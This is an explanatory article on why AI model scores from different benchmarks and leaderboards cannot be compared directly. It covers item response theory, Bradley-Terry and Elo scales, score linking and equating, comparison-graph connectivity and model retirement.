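# Comparing AI systems evaluated on different benchmarks and by different groups of human raters

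## Why scores from two leaderboards do not share a scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores. Some leaderboards report the share of a benchmark's tasks that each model completes. Others show people the outputs of two models side by side, collect votes for the better one and turn the votes into ratings. No leaderboard covers every model, and few models have a score on every benchmark, so comparing two systems often requires comparing scores from different leaderboards. Examiners faced the same problem long before AI, when students took different exams, and much of the relevant theory comes from educational testing.

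An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A pool is a set of scores from one version of a benchmark, one leaderboard or one group of raters.

Suppose model A scores 70% on one benchmark, model C scores 60% on another, and no model took both. If the benchmarks are equally hard, A is better by ten points. If the second is harder and A would score only 60% on it, the models are equal. If A would score only 46% on it, C is well ahead. The two published scores are consistent with all three cases. Adding more items of the same kind would make each score more precise but would not reveal the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

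### Two formulas for a score

Item response theory, which psychometricians developed in the 1950s and 1960s, separates the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the item. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and in its simplest form it sets the probability of a correct answer at

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model has ability 1.5 and an item has difficulty 0.5, the margin is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the formula predicts a 73% chance of success. The unit of this scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so even odds are 0 logits.

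Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter form accounts for this with a slope a, so the probability becomes σ(a(θ − b)). The model in the example succeeds 88% of the time with a slope of 2 and 62% of the time with a slope of 0.5.

For the opening case, we assume for simplicity that all items within a benchmark are equally difficult and have a slope of 1. A score of 70% puts A's ability 0.85 logits above the difficulty of the first benchmark, and a score of 60% puts C's ability 0.41 logits above that of the second. A's lead over C is therefore 0.44 logits minus however much harder the second benchmark is, which cannot be determined from the published scores. If the second is one logit harder, A trails C by 0.56 logits.

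Two equally difficult tests can still produce different scores if their answer formats differ. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random gets about 25%. A common extension of the formula adds this floor, so a model that would score 60% on open questions scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70%, on multiple choice. A's 70% on multiple choice and C's 60% on open questions could therefore reflect the same performance.

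For votes between pairs of models, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, give it in the form that AI leaderboards use:

P(i beats j) = σ(θi − θj).

The opponent's strength stands where the item's difficulty stood. A fitting program looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

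Most sites publish these strengths as Elo points and not as logits. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To convert, Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* multiplies the natural-log strength by 400/ln 10 and adds an arbitrary constant. Since 400/ln 10 is about 174, one logit is about 174 Elo points. (Some descriptions give the multiplier as 400, which is right for strengths in base-10 logarithms.)

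On September 29, 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 1195 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev] scored 1000 on the *Text to Image Leaderboard* run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The 195-point gap is 1.12 logits, and σ(1.12) is 0.75, so the ratings predict that raters prefer the OpenAI model's image in about three out of four pairs.

The word "Elo" can be misleading here. Strictly, Elo is a method that updates ratings after each game, assuming that a player's strength changes over time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes how the best-known voting site for chatbots used that method from its launch and then switched to a Bradley-Terry fit. The site kept the Elo name and scale after the switch.

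### An arbitrary zero, and sometimes an arbitrary unit

Both formulas depend only on differences. Add a constant k to every ability and every difficulty, and the constant cancels:

σ((θ + k) − (b + k)) = σ(θ − b).

Adding the same constant k to every model's score changes no prediction, so data from the pool cannot determine k and someone has to choose it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set the strength of the first model to 0. Arena, the company that now runs the former Chatbot Arena, stretches its coefficients to the range of chess ratings and then adds 1000, calling this "a purely cosmetic transformation". Artificial Analysis fixes FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Its leaderboard therefore shows a margin of error of zero for that model, even though the model's strength is not known with any special certainty.

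The choice of zero point doesn't affect comparisons within a pool, but it makes direct comparisons between two pools meaningless. Suppose one site rates A at 1200 and B at 1100, and another rates C at 1150 and D at 1000. The second site's operator could add 300 points to every score without changing any prediction about C against D, but C would move from 50 points below A to 250 points above.

With free slopes, the unit is arbitrary as well. Multiplying all abilities and difficulties by a number s and dividing every slope by s leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. A program that fits the two-parameter form must therefore fix a unit as well as a zero, often by setting the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. The unit then depends on which test-takers were in the pool.

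The Bradley-Terry model has no slope parameter, so its unit is nominally always the logit, but a logit can represent different amounts of quality in different groups of raters. Suppose a second group judges the same images with the same tastes as the group in the earlier example, except that one vote in five is a random click. The stronger model's win rate drops from 75% to 70%, and the estimated gap shrinks from 195 points to 150.

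Real leaderboards show both effects. Artificial Analysis and Arena both rate image generators from blind pairwise votes. The table lists six models' ratings on the Artificial Analysis board and in the Art category of the text-to-image board that Arena (2026) published two months later.

| Model | Artificial Analysis, September 29, 2026 | Arena (Art), November 29, 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
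| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | 1422 | 227 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 1148 | 1333 | 185 |
| Muse Image | 1112 | 1253 | 141 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 1103 | 1276 | 173 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 1079 | 1258 | 179 |
| P-Image | 885 | 1040 | 155 |

P-Image scores 1040 on Arena but 885 on Artificial Analysis, so comparing scores across the two leaderboards can mislead. Its Arena score is close to the 1045 that Artificial Analysis gives grok-imagine-image-quality, but on Artificial Analysis's own scale the Grok model leads by 160 points, which implies that raters there would prefer it about 72% of the time.

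If the two sites' scales differed only in where they put zero, the last column would show the same number in all six rows. Instead, the numbers range from 141 to 227, and the margins of error on the Artificial Analysis scores are only 8 to 10 points either way. A difference in unit size could explain at most part of this spread. Muse Image leads Seedream 5.0 Pro by 33 points on one site and trails it by 5 on the other, and shifting or stretching a scale cannot reverse the order of two models. However, the 5-point deficit could easily be noise. The dates, categories and some model settings also differ between the sites, so the table cannot show how much the two groups of raters disagree.

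Score gaps between models are safer to compare across leaderboards than the scores themselves, because subtraction cancels each leaderboard's zero point, but comparing them is still not safe. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported in August that the new model scored 79 points above MAI-Image-2.5 on Arena's overall board. In September, the gap between the same two models on Artificial Analysis was 45 points. These gaps correspond to win rates of 61% and 56% for the newer model over the older one.

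Even scores published by the same company can be on different scales. In *Arena-Rank*, LMArena (Arena's earlier name) presents the code used to fit its leaderboards and runs it on one public dataset of votes, where Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1124. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, the same model ranked 95th, and Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527. The 403-point difference between 1124 and 1527 doesn't measure how much better the newer model is, because the two scores come from fits to different sets of models and votes.

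### How pools come apart

Separate zeros would matter little if all models faced the same items and the same judges, because one fit could then cover all the models. Pools are separate because their evaluation setups differ, and four differences explain most cases.

**Different items.** Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that includes two coding tests with different items. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model makes 132 changes to open-source projects, which are graded by tests and an AI judge. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks, each graded pass or fail. A model that scores 50% on one test and a model that scores 55% on the other are in the same position as A and C.

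**Different models.** A rating is relative to the other models in the same fit, so a model outside it has no place on that scale until some result connects it to the models in the fit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Reve 2.1 joined the text-to-image board in July 2026, but the model was not among the 165 on Artificial Analysis' board at the end of September.

Arena takes votes from the public, while Artificial Analysis now uses private evaluators, whom it screens and then gives hints about what to look for in each pair of images. The two groups may want different things from an image, and one may look more carefully than the other.

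**Changed versions or test conditions.** These changes are the easiest difference to miss because the name on the leaderboard often stays the same. On May 12, 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into contests between two models. According to its changelog, these votes lean toward longer queries, harder prompts and coding. Arena also found two new biases in them, including one in favor of the answer on the left, and added terms to its statistical model to correct for both. Such terms can remove a bias that Arena has identified, but the mix of prompts still differs from the old one.

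Several of these differences can occur at once. In June 2026, an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which used votes from the site's users, rated both GPT Image 1.5 and HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 at 1265. By late September their ratings were 1105 and 1020, which predict that GPT Image 1.5 would win 62% of comparisons between the two. Moving the scale's zero point alone would have lowered both ratings by the same amount, but they fell by 160 and 245 points. The raters, the prompts and the anchor may all have changed, and the published ratings do not show how much each contributed.

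Operators sometimes change a leaderboard's scale on purpose. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that the second version of GDPval-AA, one of its tests of office work, would set its Elo scale relative to human performance. The scale of the company's overall index had changed earlier, when version 4.0 replaced several of its tests with harder ones. Scores fell even though no model had become worse. VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on the new version, compared with 73 on the old. The index has since reached version 5.0, and Raschka (2026), who republishes its scores in a gallery of AI models, records the date of each download and checks the index version before updating a figure.

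## What it takes for two scores to be comparable

Anyone can compute a conversion between two leaderboards. The six image generators compared above average 1087 on Artificial Analysis and 1264 on Arena, and the standard deviation of their ratings is 1.18 times as large on Arena. Matching the means and standard deviations gives

y = μY + (σY / σX)(x − μX),

where x is a score on Artificial Analysis, y is its counterpart on Arena, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on each board. The formula turns the Grok model's 1045 into 1214. Psychometricians call such a rule, which converts scores from one pool to the scale of another, a link.

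The formula always returns an answer. Moses (2025) points out in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that it could align two sets of random numbers, and the converted scores would predict nothing. Someone who quotes the converted score of 1214 could be making any of three claims. Under equating, 1214 is interchangeable with a rating the model earned on Arena. Under concordance, 1214 has the same position on Arena as 1045 has on Artificial Analysis, within a stated population of models. Under prediction, 1214 is a forecast of the rating Arena's voters would give the model.

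Writers on educational testing use different names for these claims. Dorans (1999), in *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores*, distinguishes equating, scaling and prediction, and uses scaling to produce concordance tables. Holland, in *A Framework and History for Score Linking*, describes a similar framework that he developed with Dorans. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), a chapter of its report *Uncommon Measures*, draws on work by Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn and adds a weaker category, moderation. Moderation matches the score distributions of different tests taken by different groups, and supports only very general comparisons. Matching percentiles on two leaderboards with different models would be moderation. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, had already warned against believing that statistical methods can make all tests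 comparable.

### Why a prediction does not run backwards

The best straight-line prediction multiplies the slope of the link by ρ, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

predicted y = μY + ρ(σY / σX)(x − μX).

Suppose the correlation ρ between tests X and Y is 0.7, and a model scores two standard deviations above the mean on X. Its predicted score on Y is 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Predicting back from 1.4 on Y gives 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98 on X. An extreme score on one test partly reflects luck and skills that the other test doesn't measure, so models with extreme scores on either test tend to be closer to average on the other. The mean-and-spread link doesn't use ρ, so it converts 2 on X to 2 on Y, and 2 on Y back to 2 on X.

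Predicted scores also vary less than actual scores, as the National Research Council notes. Here their standard deviation is 0.7 times that of actual scores on Y. A leaderboard that filled its gaps with predictions would make the models with missing results look too close to average.

The typical error of the prediction is √(1 − ρ²) standard deviations, or 0.71 in this example. Knowing the score on X therefore reduces uncertainty about the score on Y by 29%, compared with knowing only the average score on Y. Dorans doubts that one score can validly stand in for another unless the reduction is at least 50%, which requires a correlation of 0.866, though he concedes that any cutoff is arbitrary.

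A mean-and-spread conversion predicts scores less accurately than regression does. Moses gives its reduction in uncertainty as 1 − √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The reduction is 23% at a correlation of 0.7 and zero at 0.5. Below 0.5, guessing the average for every model would be more accurate than using the converted scores.

### Five requirements for equating

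The usual list of requirements comes from *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000). Moses calls them aspirational, since real tests are unlikely to meet them perfectly. Two AI examples show how much tests can differ in how closely they meet the requirements. In the first, a developer writes 600 mathematics problems to a single specification and splits them at random into forms X and Y. In the second, someone wants to convert scores on a coding benchmark into ratings on a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer.

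Both tests must measure the same construct, meaning the ability or quality their makers intend them to measure. The two mathematics forms do, although one may be harder. In the First World War, the US Army assigned items at random to the five forms of its Alpha intelligence test, and Holland reports that Form B was still harder than the others. Equating removes accidental differences in difficulty like this one. The coding benchmark and the preference leaderboard don't meet the requirement, because equating cannot remove the difference between code that passes its tests and an answer that people like.

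Moses adds the related requirement that test-takers work under the same conditions, including instructions, timing, aids and scoring. The mathematics forms would not meet it if models could run code on X but not on Y. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on one benchmark. The gap is evidence about the models if both ran inside the same supporting software, but it compares two complete systems if each ran inside a separately optimized agent. The paper concludes that scores from these two designs are not interchangeable, even on the same benchmark.

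The tests must also be equally reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than measurement error. Forms X and Y have 300 problems each, so their reliabilities should be close. Suppose instead that X had only 30 problems, and a developer wanted to advertise a score of at least 70% for a model that solves 60% of such problems in the long run. If all the problems are equally hard, the model has about an 18% chance of reaching 70% on the 30-problem form and less than one chance in a thousand on the 300-problem form. The National Research Council repeats the traditional advice that test-takers who expect to do badly and are willing to gamble should choose the less reliable form. The coding benchmark and the leaderboard would be equally reliable only by coincidence, because a rating becomes more precise as votes come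 in, while the number of coding tasks stays fixed.

Symmetry requires the link from Y to X to undo the link from X to Y, so regression can't be used as the link. Symmetry is the easiest requirement to meet because the mean-and-spread formula is symmetric for any two tests, including the coding benchmark and the leaderboard.

Equity means that it should not matter which form of a test a person takes. Frederic Lord, who introduced the idea in 1980, required the whole distribution of possible scores to match at every ability level. He showed that imperfectly reliable forms can meet this standard only if they are strictly parallel, in which case they need no equating. Brennan (2010), in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*, therefore quotes the saying that equating is "either impossible or unnecessary".

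Brennan studies two weaker conditions. First-order equity requires a test-taker's average score over many sittings to be the same on both forms after conversion, and second-order equity requires the variance of those scores to be the same. The forms with 30 and 300 problems meet the first condition if one compares percentages, because the model averages 60% on both. They fail the second, and the developer could exploit that failure. Brennan proves that equal reliability is enough for first-order equity when the link is a straight line that matches means and spreads.

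*Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* identifies a wrong assumption in Lord's proof, though not in the theorem, and shows that relaxing the problem reverses the result. Testers can then equate any two forms that measure the same ability, whatever their reliability or length. They still could not equate the coding benchmark with the preference leaderboard, because the two measure different abilities, and the developer of a model that writes likable answers but buggy code would have a clear reason to prefer the leaderboard.

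California faced a similar incentive when it considered letting school districts choose among commercial tests and then linking the results. According to the National Research Council, many experts said the results could not be linked satisfactorily, and many people feared that districts would pick the test that best fit their own curriculum. The state dropped the plan and chose one test for everyone.

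The remaining requirement is population invariance, which means that the link should be the same whichever group of test-takers it is computed from. Forms X and Y should roughly satisfy it. For the coding benchmark, suppose that specialized coding models with a score of 60% have leaderboard ratings of about 1350, while general chat models with the same score have ratings of about 1450. A link computed from an equal mix of the two would convert 60% to about 1400, which is 50 points too high for the coding models and 50 points too low for the chat models. Adding more models of each kind would not reduce the error.

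Dorans and Holland measure such dependence as the root mean square gap between the group links and the overall link, divided by the standard deviation of the target scores. If leaderboard ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the result here is 0.5. A study that linked North Carolina's state test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of student achievement, had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The National Research Council took even these smaller differences as evidence that the link was unsuitable for predicting individual students' scores.

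The link between the two image leaderboards also depends on which models are used to calculate it. Without P-Image, the weakest of the six, the slope rises from 1.18 to 1.57, and the Grok model's score of 1045 converts to 1179 instead of 1214. Six models are too few to show whether the two groups of raters treat weak models differently, but a reader who sees only the 1214 can't tell how much it depends on one model.

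### A useful table without interchangeable scores

American colleges accept either of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, so they often need to compare applicants who took different ones. The tests' makers, the College Board and ACT, published official conversion tables based on nearly 600,000 students in the class of 2017 who took both (ACT, 2018). The tables match an SAT total of 1400 out of 1600 with an ACT composite of 31 out of 36. A college that requires 1400 for a scholarship can therefore require 31 from ACT applicants and be about equally selective, if its applicants resemble the students in the study.

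ACT explains that the tables do not equate scores. The College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* tells users to interpret converted scores as having the same rank as the originals within a group of students who take both tests at about the same time. The tests also differ in content. In the versions researchers have compared, mathematics made up half of the SAT total and a quarter of the ACT total, so a student who is much better at mathematics than at reading would probably do better on the SAT than the conversion from the ACT suggests. Moses attributes much of the difference between the links for men and women, and between those for racial and ethnic groups, to this difference in content.

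The College Board also warns against converting averages. Two students with ACT scores of 36 and 10 average 23, which converts to 1140 on the SAT in the published table. Converting their scores separately gives 1590 and 630, which average 1110. Converting a developer's average score across several models can cause the same error, unless the conversion is linear.

A concordance can also become outdated when one of its tests changes. ACT (2025) announced a redesign that made the science section optional for many students and cut the answer choices in mathematics from five to four, which raises the expected score from random guessing. The 1–36 scale stayed the same. Colleges still use the 2018 table, and ACT expects a new study in 2027.

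The table is useful partly because a wide range of students take both tests. In the data Dorans analyzed in 1999, the correlation between the two composite scores was 0.92, which means that knowing one score removes about 60% of the uncertainty about the other. He noted that correlations fall sharply within a narrow range of scores. ACT mathematics scores would be of little use for distinguishing among students who scored at least 750 out of 800 in SAT mathematics.

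The same problem affects comparisons between frontier AI models, which often have similar scores. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.92 across all models, but the frontier models' scores on one of them vary only a quarter as much as the scores of all models. If the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among the frontier models is about 0.51. A conversion between the benchmarks that works well for separating weak models from strong ones may therefore rank the strongest ones poorly.

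### What someone could say about two frontier models

Suppose model P scores 2 standard deviations above the mean on test X, and model Q scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on test Y. Neither model took the other test, but the means and standard deviations come from a population of earlier models that took both.

If X and Y are equated forms of one mathematics test, we could say that P did half a standard deviation better than Q on the mathematics in the test, though both scores would still contain measurement error. With a reliability of 0.95 on each form, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 standard deviations, so P's lead is only about 1.6 standard errors.

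If X is a coding benchmark and Y is a preference leaderboard, a concordance would show only that P ranks higher among the earlier models on coding than Q does on preference. It would not show that voters would prefer P to Q. A correlation of 0.7 between X and Y would also fall below the 0.866 that Dorans recommends as the minimum for publishing a concordance.

Prediction places P slightly below Q on the leaderboard, whereas the concordance placed P higher. At a correlation of 0.7, P's predicted leaderboard score is 1.4, compared with Q's 1.5. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, P has about a 44% chance of outscoring Q there. On the coding benchmark, Q's predicted score is 1.05, and Q has about a 9% chance of beating P's 2. P would therefore very likely win on coding, and the two models have nearly even chances on the leaderboard, but these forecasts can't be combined into a claim that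 one model is better overall.

Holland warns that such forecasts are also less dependable for test-takers unlike those in the original data. New frontier models may well differ from the earlier ones, because they are often stronger than any model evaluated on both tests, and their developers may have trained them differently.

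## When results connect two groups of models, and how strongly

Linking two tests requires models that took both. An analyst who has the individual results, not just the published scores, can skip the linking and rate the models from both pools in one fit, as long as some results connect the pools.

A comparison graph shows whether results connect two groups of models. For pairwise votes, each model is a node, and an edge joins two models if at least one rater has compared them. For a benchmark, models and items are both nodes, and an edge joins a model to every item it attempted. The graph is connected if a chain of edges leads from any node to any other. If raters compared model A with B and B with C, the votes connect A and C even if no rater compared them directly. Similarly, a model that attempted items from two benchmarks connects the models that attempted only the first to those that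 attempted only the second.

An item's difficulty plays the same role as an opponent's strength, so solving an item counts as a win against it and failing counts as a loss. The arguments below are about votes, but they also hold for tables of models and items if all items have the same slope.

### Why unconnected groups cannot be compared

Suppose that A beat B in 75 of 100 votes, C beat D in 60 of 100, and no rater compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed votes for given strengths, is proportional to

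σ(θA − θB)^75 × σ(θB − θA)^25 × σ(θC − θD)^60 × σ(θD − θC)^40.

Adding any constant k to the strengths of both A and B leaves the likelihood unchanged. The first two factors depend only on the difference between their strengths, which stays the same, and the last two don't involve A or B.

The votes put A 1.10 logits above B and C 0.41 logits above D. If B and D are equally strong, A leads C by 0.69 logits. If B is two logits weaker than D, A trails C by 1.31. Both cases fit the votes equally well.

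The argument works for any graph with separate parts. Each vote contributes a factor that contains the score difference between two models joined by an edge, and those models are always in the same part. Shifting all the scores in a part by the same amount changes none of these differences. Each part therefore has its own arbitrary zero, and the data don't determine how far apart these zeros are. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE...*, conclude that no amount of data can rank two models from different parts if the design allows no comparisons between the parts.

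The same problem arises with AI agents, whose scores depend on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. Suppose the log-odds of success are the sum of a model effect α and a scaffold effect γ, and that A and B ran only in scaffold 1 while C and D ran only in scaffold 2. Raising the effects of A and B by k and lowering the effect of scaffold 1 by k changes no prediction for these runs. A could therefore score higher than C because it is a better model or because scaffold 1 is better.

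Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove that this ambiguity disappears when the graph is connected. If two sets of effects give the same prediction for every combination of model and scaffold in the data, and A's effect is higher by k in the second set, then the effect of every scaffold that A used must be lower by k in that set. The effect of every other model that used one of those scaffolds must then be higher by k, and so on along the edges. In a connected graph this reaches every model, so all the model effects rise by k and the differences between them stay the same. In the example, running C in scaffold 1 would connect the graph. The proof assumes that each scaffold helps every model equally, but the paper's results show that this is often wrong.

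Hardy and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Most combinations are missing, but nine models appear on every benchmark, and one scaffold appears on eight. The ninth benchmark shares a different scaffold with AssistantBench, a test of web tasks. When the researchers removed AssistantBench, they disconnected that scaffold from the others, but the nine common models still connected the benchmarks, and the main estimates changed little.

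### Connected results without a finite estimate

Suppose raters compare two models ten times, B from one group and C from another, and these are the only votes between the groups. The votes form a bridge, a set of results that joins two otherwise separate parts of the graph. The graph is now connected, but if B wins all ten votes, the fit still has no finite answer.

If B's lead is d logits, the probability of ten straight wins is σ(d)^10. That is 28% for a lead of two logits, 83% for four and 98% for six. A larger lead always makes the ten wins more likely, so the likelihood has no maximum and the votes set no upper limit on the lead. They do set a rough lower limit, since a lead of less than 183 Elo points would produce ten straight wins less than 5% of the time.

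The mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. published the exact condition for a finite and unique estimate in 1957. For every way of splitting the models into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every model to every other model. The condition fails if any model is undefeated or if any group of models never loses to the rest.

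A single loss for B satisfies the condition in the example, but the estimate is still too imprecise to be useful. If B wins nine of the ten votes, its estimated lead is 382 Elo points, with an approximate 95% interval of plus or minus 359 points.

On a benchmark, Ford's condition fails if a model solves every item it attempts or if there is an item that no model solves. A new model that solves every item on an old benchmark is connected to the earlier models that took the benchmark, but its results give only a lower limit on its ability. Similarly, the results give no upper limit on the difficulty of an item that no model solves.

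### Finite numbers from a penalty or a prior

Many fitting programs return finite scores even when Ford's condition fails or the graph has separate parts. One way to do this is to add a penalty for large strengths. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, for example, includes a term λ‖θ‖ in its formula, where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the strengths and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

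If the graph has two separate parts, adding the same amount to every strength in one part leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the penalty alone determines how far apart the two parts are. A penalty on squared strengths is smallest when each part's average is zero, and a penalty on absolute strengths is smallest when each part's median is zero. If an analyst fitted votes on 2023 chatbots together with votes on 2026 chatbots, and no votes compared a chatbot from one year with a chatbot from the other, the squared penalty would give both groups the same average strength.

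A Bayesian analysis replaces the penalty with a prior, a probability distribution for the models' strengths before any votes. The prior also produces a margin of error, which can make the comparison look well supported. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 models an independent bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of one logit, and the models form two unconnected groups of 50. Votes within the groups give no information about the gap between the group averages. After any number of these votes, the estimated gap is still zero, with a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2 logits. The 95% interval is only 68 Elo points either way, though no rater has compared models across the groups. With five models in each group, the interval would be 215 points either way, so adding models makes the comparison appear more precise without adding any evidence about the gap.

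Priors can legitimately stabilize estimates when data are sparse but connected. Hardy and colleagues use them this way, and state that a prior cannot create evidence for comparisons between disconnected parts. Bong and Rinaldo describe another method, which restricts all strengths to a fixed range. This guarantees an estimate even when Ford's condition fails, but it requires knowing the range in advance, which they consider unrealistic in many settings.

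Readers can test for this problem by refitting with a wider prior. In the example of ten straight wins, the most probable lead is about 370 Elo points when the priors for B and C have a standard deviation of one logit, and about 553 when they have a standard deviation of two. With a few hundred mixed results between B and C, the same change would barely affect the estimate.

### Measuring the strength of a connection

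A connection can satisfy Ford's condition and still be too weak to support a comparison. To measure its strength, give each edge the weight

w = n p(1 − p),

where n is the number of votes between the two models and p is the probability that the first one wins. An evenly matched pair has a weight of n/4. If no other votes bear on the pair, the variance of the estimated difference between them is about 1/w. Lopsided pairs have less weight because a vote with a predictable outcome provides little information.

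This makes the comparison graph behave like an electrical circuit in which each edge is a resistor with resistance 1/w. Resistances add along a chain, and weights add when separate routes join the same two points. The effective resistance between two models is the resistance of the whole network measured from one to the other. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that this effective resistance gives the variance of the estimated difference between the two models when the number of models is large and the graph meets certain conditions.

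The standard way to compute it uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of a model's edges, and each other entry is minus the weight of the edge between two models. If A and B have 100 even votes, and B and C have another 100, the Laplacian L is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 25 | −25 | 0 |
| **B** | −25 | 50 | −25 |
| **C** | 0 | −25 | 25 |

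The effective resistance between models i and j is

R = L⁺ii + L⁺jj − 2L⁺ij,

where L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L, a substitute for the inverse that L doesn't have. Between A and C, R is 0.08, which is also what the circuit rule gives: 1/25 + 1/25. The standard error is √0.08, or 0.28 logits, so the 95% interval for the difference between A and C is about 96 Elo points either way.

If two groups of models each have so many internal votes that the differences within each group are almost exactly known, the uncertainty about the gap between the groups comes only from the bridge. For a bridge of one evenly matched pair with 100 votes, the variance is 4/100 and the standard error is 0.2 logits, or 35 Elo points. The table gives the result for this bridge and several others.

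| Connection between the groups | Variance (squared logits) | 95% interval (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| One even pair, 100 votes | 0.04 | ±68 |
| One even pair, 2,500 votes | 0.0016 | ±14 |
| Two even pairs, 100 votes each | 0.02 | ±48 |
| One pair with a 90% favorite, 100 votes | 0.11 | ±113 |
| Three 100-vote bridges in a row, through two other groups | 0.12 | ±118 |

The interval shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of votes. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 4,600 evenly split votes on the bridge.

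More votes within the groups can't make up for a weak bridge. Suppose the comparison between a model and the bridging model in its own group has a variance of 0.01, and the same is true in the other group. Adding the bridge's variance of 0.04 gives a total of 0.06, and the interval is about 83 points either way. A million more votes within the groups would reduce that to about 68 points, as would another 100 votes on the bridge.

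If the models within each group are densely compared, two separate 100-vote bridges measure the gap between the groups as precisely as one 200-vote bridge. Having two bridges also lets an analyst compare two estimates of the gap to check whether the bridging pairs are typical, which is impossible with only one. The estimates would need to differ by about 96 Elo points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

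A bridge also gives individual votes unusual influence. No other results affect the estimated gap, so it equals the log-odds of the bridge votes. If 100 bridge votes were split 50–50 and five had gone the other way, making the result 55–45, every model in one group would gain 35 Elo points on every model in the other.

### From one pair to the whole graph

Algebraic connectivity, written λ₂, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian and measures how well connected the whole graph is. It is zero if the graph has separate parts, and 25 in the three-model example. If two groups of ten models are joined only by 100 evenly split votes between one model from each group, λ₂ cannot exceed 5, no matter how many votes compare models within the same group.

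Algebraic connectivity is useful as a warning but less informative about a particular pair of models. Han and colleagues note that the largest effective resistance in a graph is at most 2/λ₂. If λ₂ is close to 5 in the example with two groups of ten, this upper bound on the variance is about 0.4, but the actual variance across the bridge is 0.04.

Bong and Rinaldo use the same quantity to predict whether Ford's condition will hold before anyone collects votes. For d models, if λ₂ is at least twice the natural logarithm of d, the probability that the condition fails is at most 2/√d. With 100 models, this requires a λ₂ of at least 9.2 and limits the failure probability to 20%. The requirement is stricter than necessary. The groups of ten don't meet it, yet if each of the 100 votes on their bridge were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them going the same way would be negligible.

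Han and colleagues extend the theory to graphs in which some models have far more votes than others. Much earlier work assumed a fairly even spread of comparisons, which leaderboards rarely have. The new result limits the error in the difference between any two models, up to a constant, by

√(R log N) + (log N)²/λ₂,

where N is the number of models and R is the effective resistance between the two. The first term depends on the pair and the second on the whole graph. The result requires λ₂ to grow faster than (log N)² and the range of true strengths to stay bounded.

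In a random design, each pair of models has its own chance of being compared. The estimates converge on the true differences if even the least likely pair has a high enough chance, regardless of how often the other pairs are compared. A leaderboard can therefore show popular models more often without making its scores inconsistent, as long as every pair keeps a high enough chance of being compared.

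The theorem is less useful when only a few comparisons connect two large groups, because λ₂ is then small and the second term is large. The intervals in the table then rely on older theory, which assumes a fixed set of models and a growing number of votes on each edge.

In a well-connected graph, the effective resistance between two models depends mostly on how many comparisons each has had. If two models each have 1,000 even votes, spread over many well-established opponents, the variance of the difference is about 4/1,000 + 4/1,000, and the interval is about ±30 Elo points. These calculations assume that votes are independent and that each model has a single strength. Real votes may violate both assumptions, for instance when one person votes many times or groups of raters want different things.

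### What happens when a leaderboard retires models

Leaderboards often add and retire models. Arena's changelog lists 13 additions to its text leaderboard in September 2026. Once a leaderboard retires a model, it can no longer match that model against newer ones, so comparisons between old and new models depend on other models that were active alongside both.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how models were retired from Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they disclose this. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They call the 205 "silently deprecated". Retirement affected 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of models with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary models.

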